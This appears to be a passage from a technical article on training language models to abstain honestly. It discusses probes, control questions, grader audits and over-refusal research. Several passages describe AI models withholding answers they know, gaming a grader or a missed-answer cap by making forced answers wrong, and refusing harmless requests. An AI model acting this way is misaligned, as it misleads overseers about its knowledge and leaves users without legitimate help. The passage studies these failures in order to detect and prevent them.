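A probe of the model's internal state can supplement forced answers. On the logic problems, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe before training and left it unchanged. In ten models that had collapsed into making claims without checking them, the probe still ranked a random true case above a random false one 92–99% of the time, so the models' internal states still distinguished true cases from false ones even though their claims no longer reflected the difference.

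Control questions that the starting model nearly always answers correctly can reveal false abstention during training. They should resemble the rest of the data so that the model cannot learn to treat them differently. A coverage floor can then require the model to answer at least, say, 90% of them, which a model that abstained on every question would immediately fail to do.

A floor on overall coverage is riskier because it can force the model to guess. In the example, a 60% floor is incompatible with an 8% error cap, since even the best policy with that coverage gets 13% of questions wrong.

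Abstention can be checked more strictly when a question lacks necessary information. *Abstain-R1* (Zhai, Liang and Kang, 2026) rewards a model for abstaining on such questions and for correctly explaining what is missing, so a generic refusal does not earn full reward. It also rewards correct answers to answerable questions. The stricter check does not apply when the question is complete and the model lacks the fact needed to answer it.

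Finally, the test should use a different grader from the one used in training. In the experiments for *TIAR*, the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged responses in both training and evaluation, so any trick that earned undeserved reward in training would also raise the evaluation score. An earlier check found that this judge agreed with human annotators 82.3% of the time. There is no sign that the trained models exploited the judge's errors, but the results could not have revealed it if they had.

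People can estimate how many errors a grader misses by rechecking answers it accepted, but small samples give imprecise estimates. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions, with a measured error rate of 5% of all questions and a true rate of 6.25%. About 2.3% of the accepted answers are then wrong, so a sample of 200 would contain only four or five errors on average.

Checking a grader only on the latest model's output can also mislead. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies tasks with two requirements, such as a correct answer in the right format. Early in training, many failures have the wrong format, so a format checker separates successes from failures well. Once the model has learned the format, nearly all its failures are wrong answers in the right format, which the checker correctly passes, so it no longer separates them from successes.

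On mathematics problems, a perfect format checker's score for separating successes from failures fell from 0.92 to 0.52 during training (0.5 is chance). A team that mistook this drop for a decline in the checker might retrain it on recent outputs, which contain almost no format failures to learn from. In a separate study on heart recordings, this kind of retraining made that study's checker worse, and keeping old failures in the data prevented this. For abstention, this suggests keeping a permanent collection of early errors and hedged responses and testing every version of the grader on it.

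### A second constraint on missed answers

Forced answers could also be used during training to measure missed answers and enforce a cap on them. The AWA-RL method of Zhang and colleagues already gives a smaller reward for abstaining on questions that the model could answer before abstention training, and it lowers the reward further when the overall abstention rate is too high. But its estimate for each question stays fixed, so it would not detect answers that the model has learned since then but withholds, whereas a cap based on forced answers would count them.

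Such a cap would also give the model a new way to hack its reward. If the model loses reward whenever it abstains and its forced answer is right, it can avoid the loss by answering or by making the forced answer wrong. To prevent this, the designer could apply the penalty only to the decision to abstain and reward the forced answer separately for being correct. The model would then keep practising questions it declines, which might also help it recover if it starts abstaining on every question. This approach requires extra sampling on every abstention.

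### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training has a similar problem called over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones. Kim and Kumar (2026) set two rewards against each other in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. On harmful requests, the model earns one reward for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and another for giving a safe final answer. On harmless requests, it earns a reward for being helpful. They aim to make the model examine what a request involves before it decides whether to refuse.

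Adding the two rewards together failed. The safety of the answers soon stopped improving, but the other reward kept reinforcing harmful reasoning, which spread to harmless requests, where answers became less helpful. Kim and Kumar then applied each reward only to its own part of the response and computed the advantages separately. With this change, harmful reasoning increased without growing uncontrollably.

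The researchers combined how often the model resisted attacks and how often it complied with harmless requests into a score with a maximum of 1. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930, compared with 0.910 when the competing rewards covered the whole response and 0.892 without the reward for harmful reasoning. Because competing objectives can make training oscillate, they averaged the weights of four runs for each method. The experiment shows that opposing rewards can reduce needless refusals, but it used no learned multiplier and set no target rate.

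Safety refusal also differs from admitting ignorance in ways that affect the tests. A model that refuses a dangerous request may know the answer, so forcing it to answer would show only that someone had bypassed the safeguard. A designer can also use the same list of harmless requests throughout training, because whether a request is harmless does not depend on the model. But "I don't know" is honest only if the model lacks the answer, so the designer has to measure what the model knows again as it learns.
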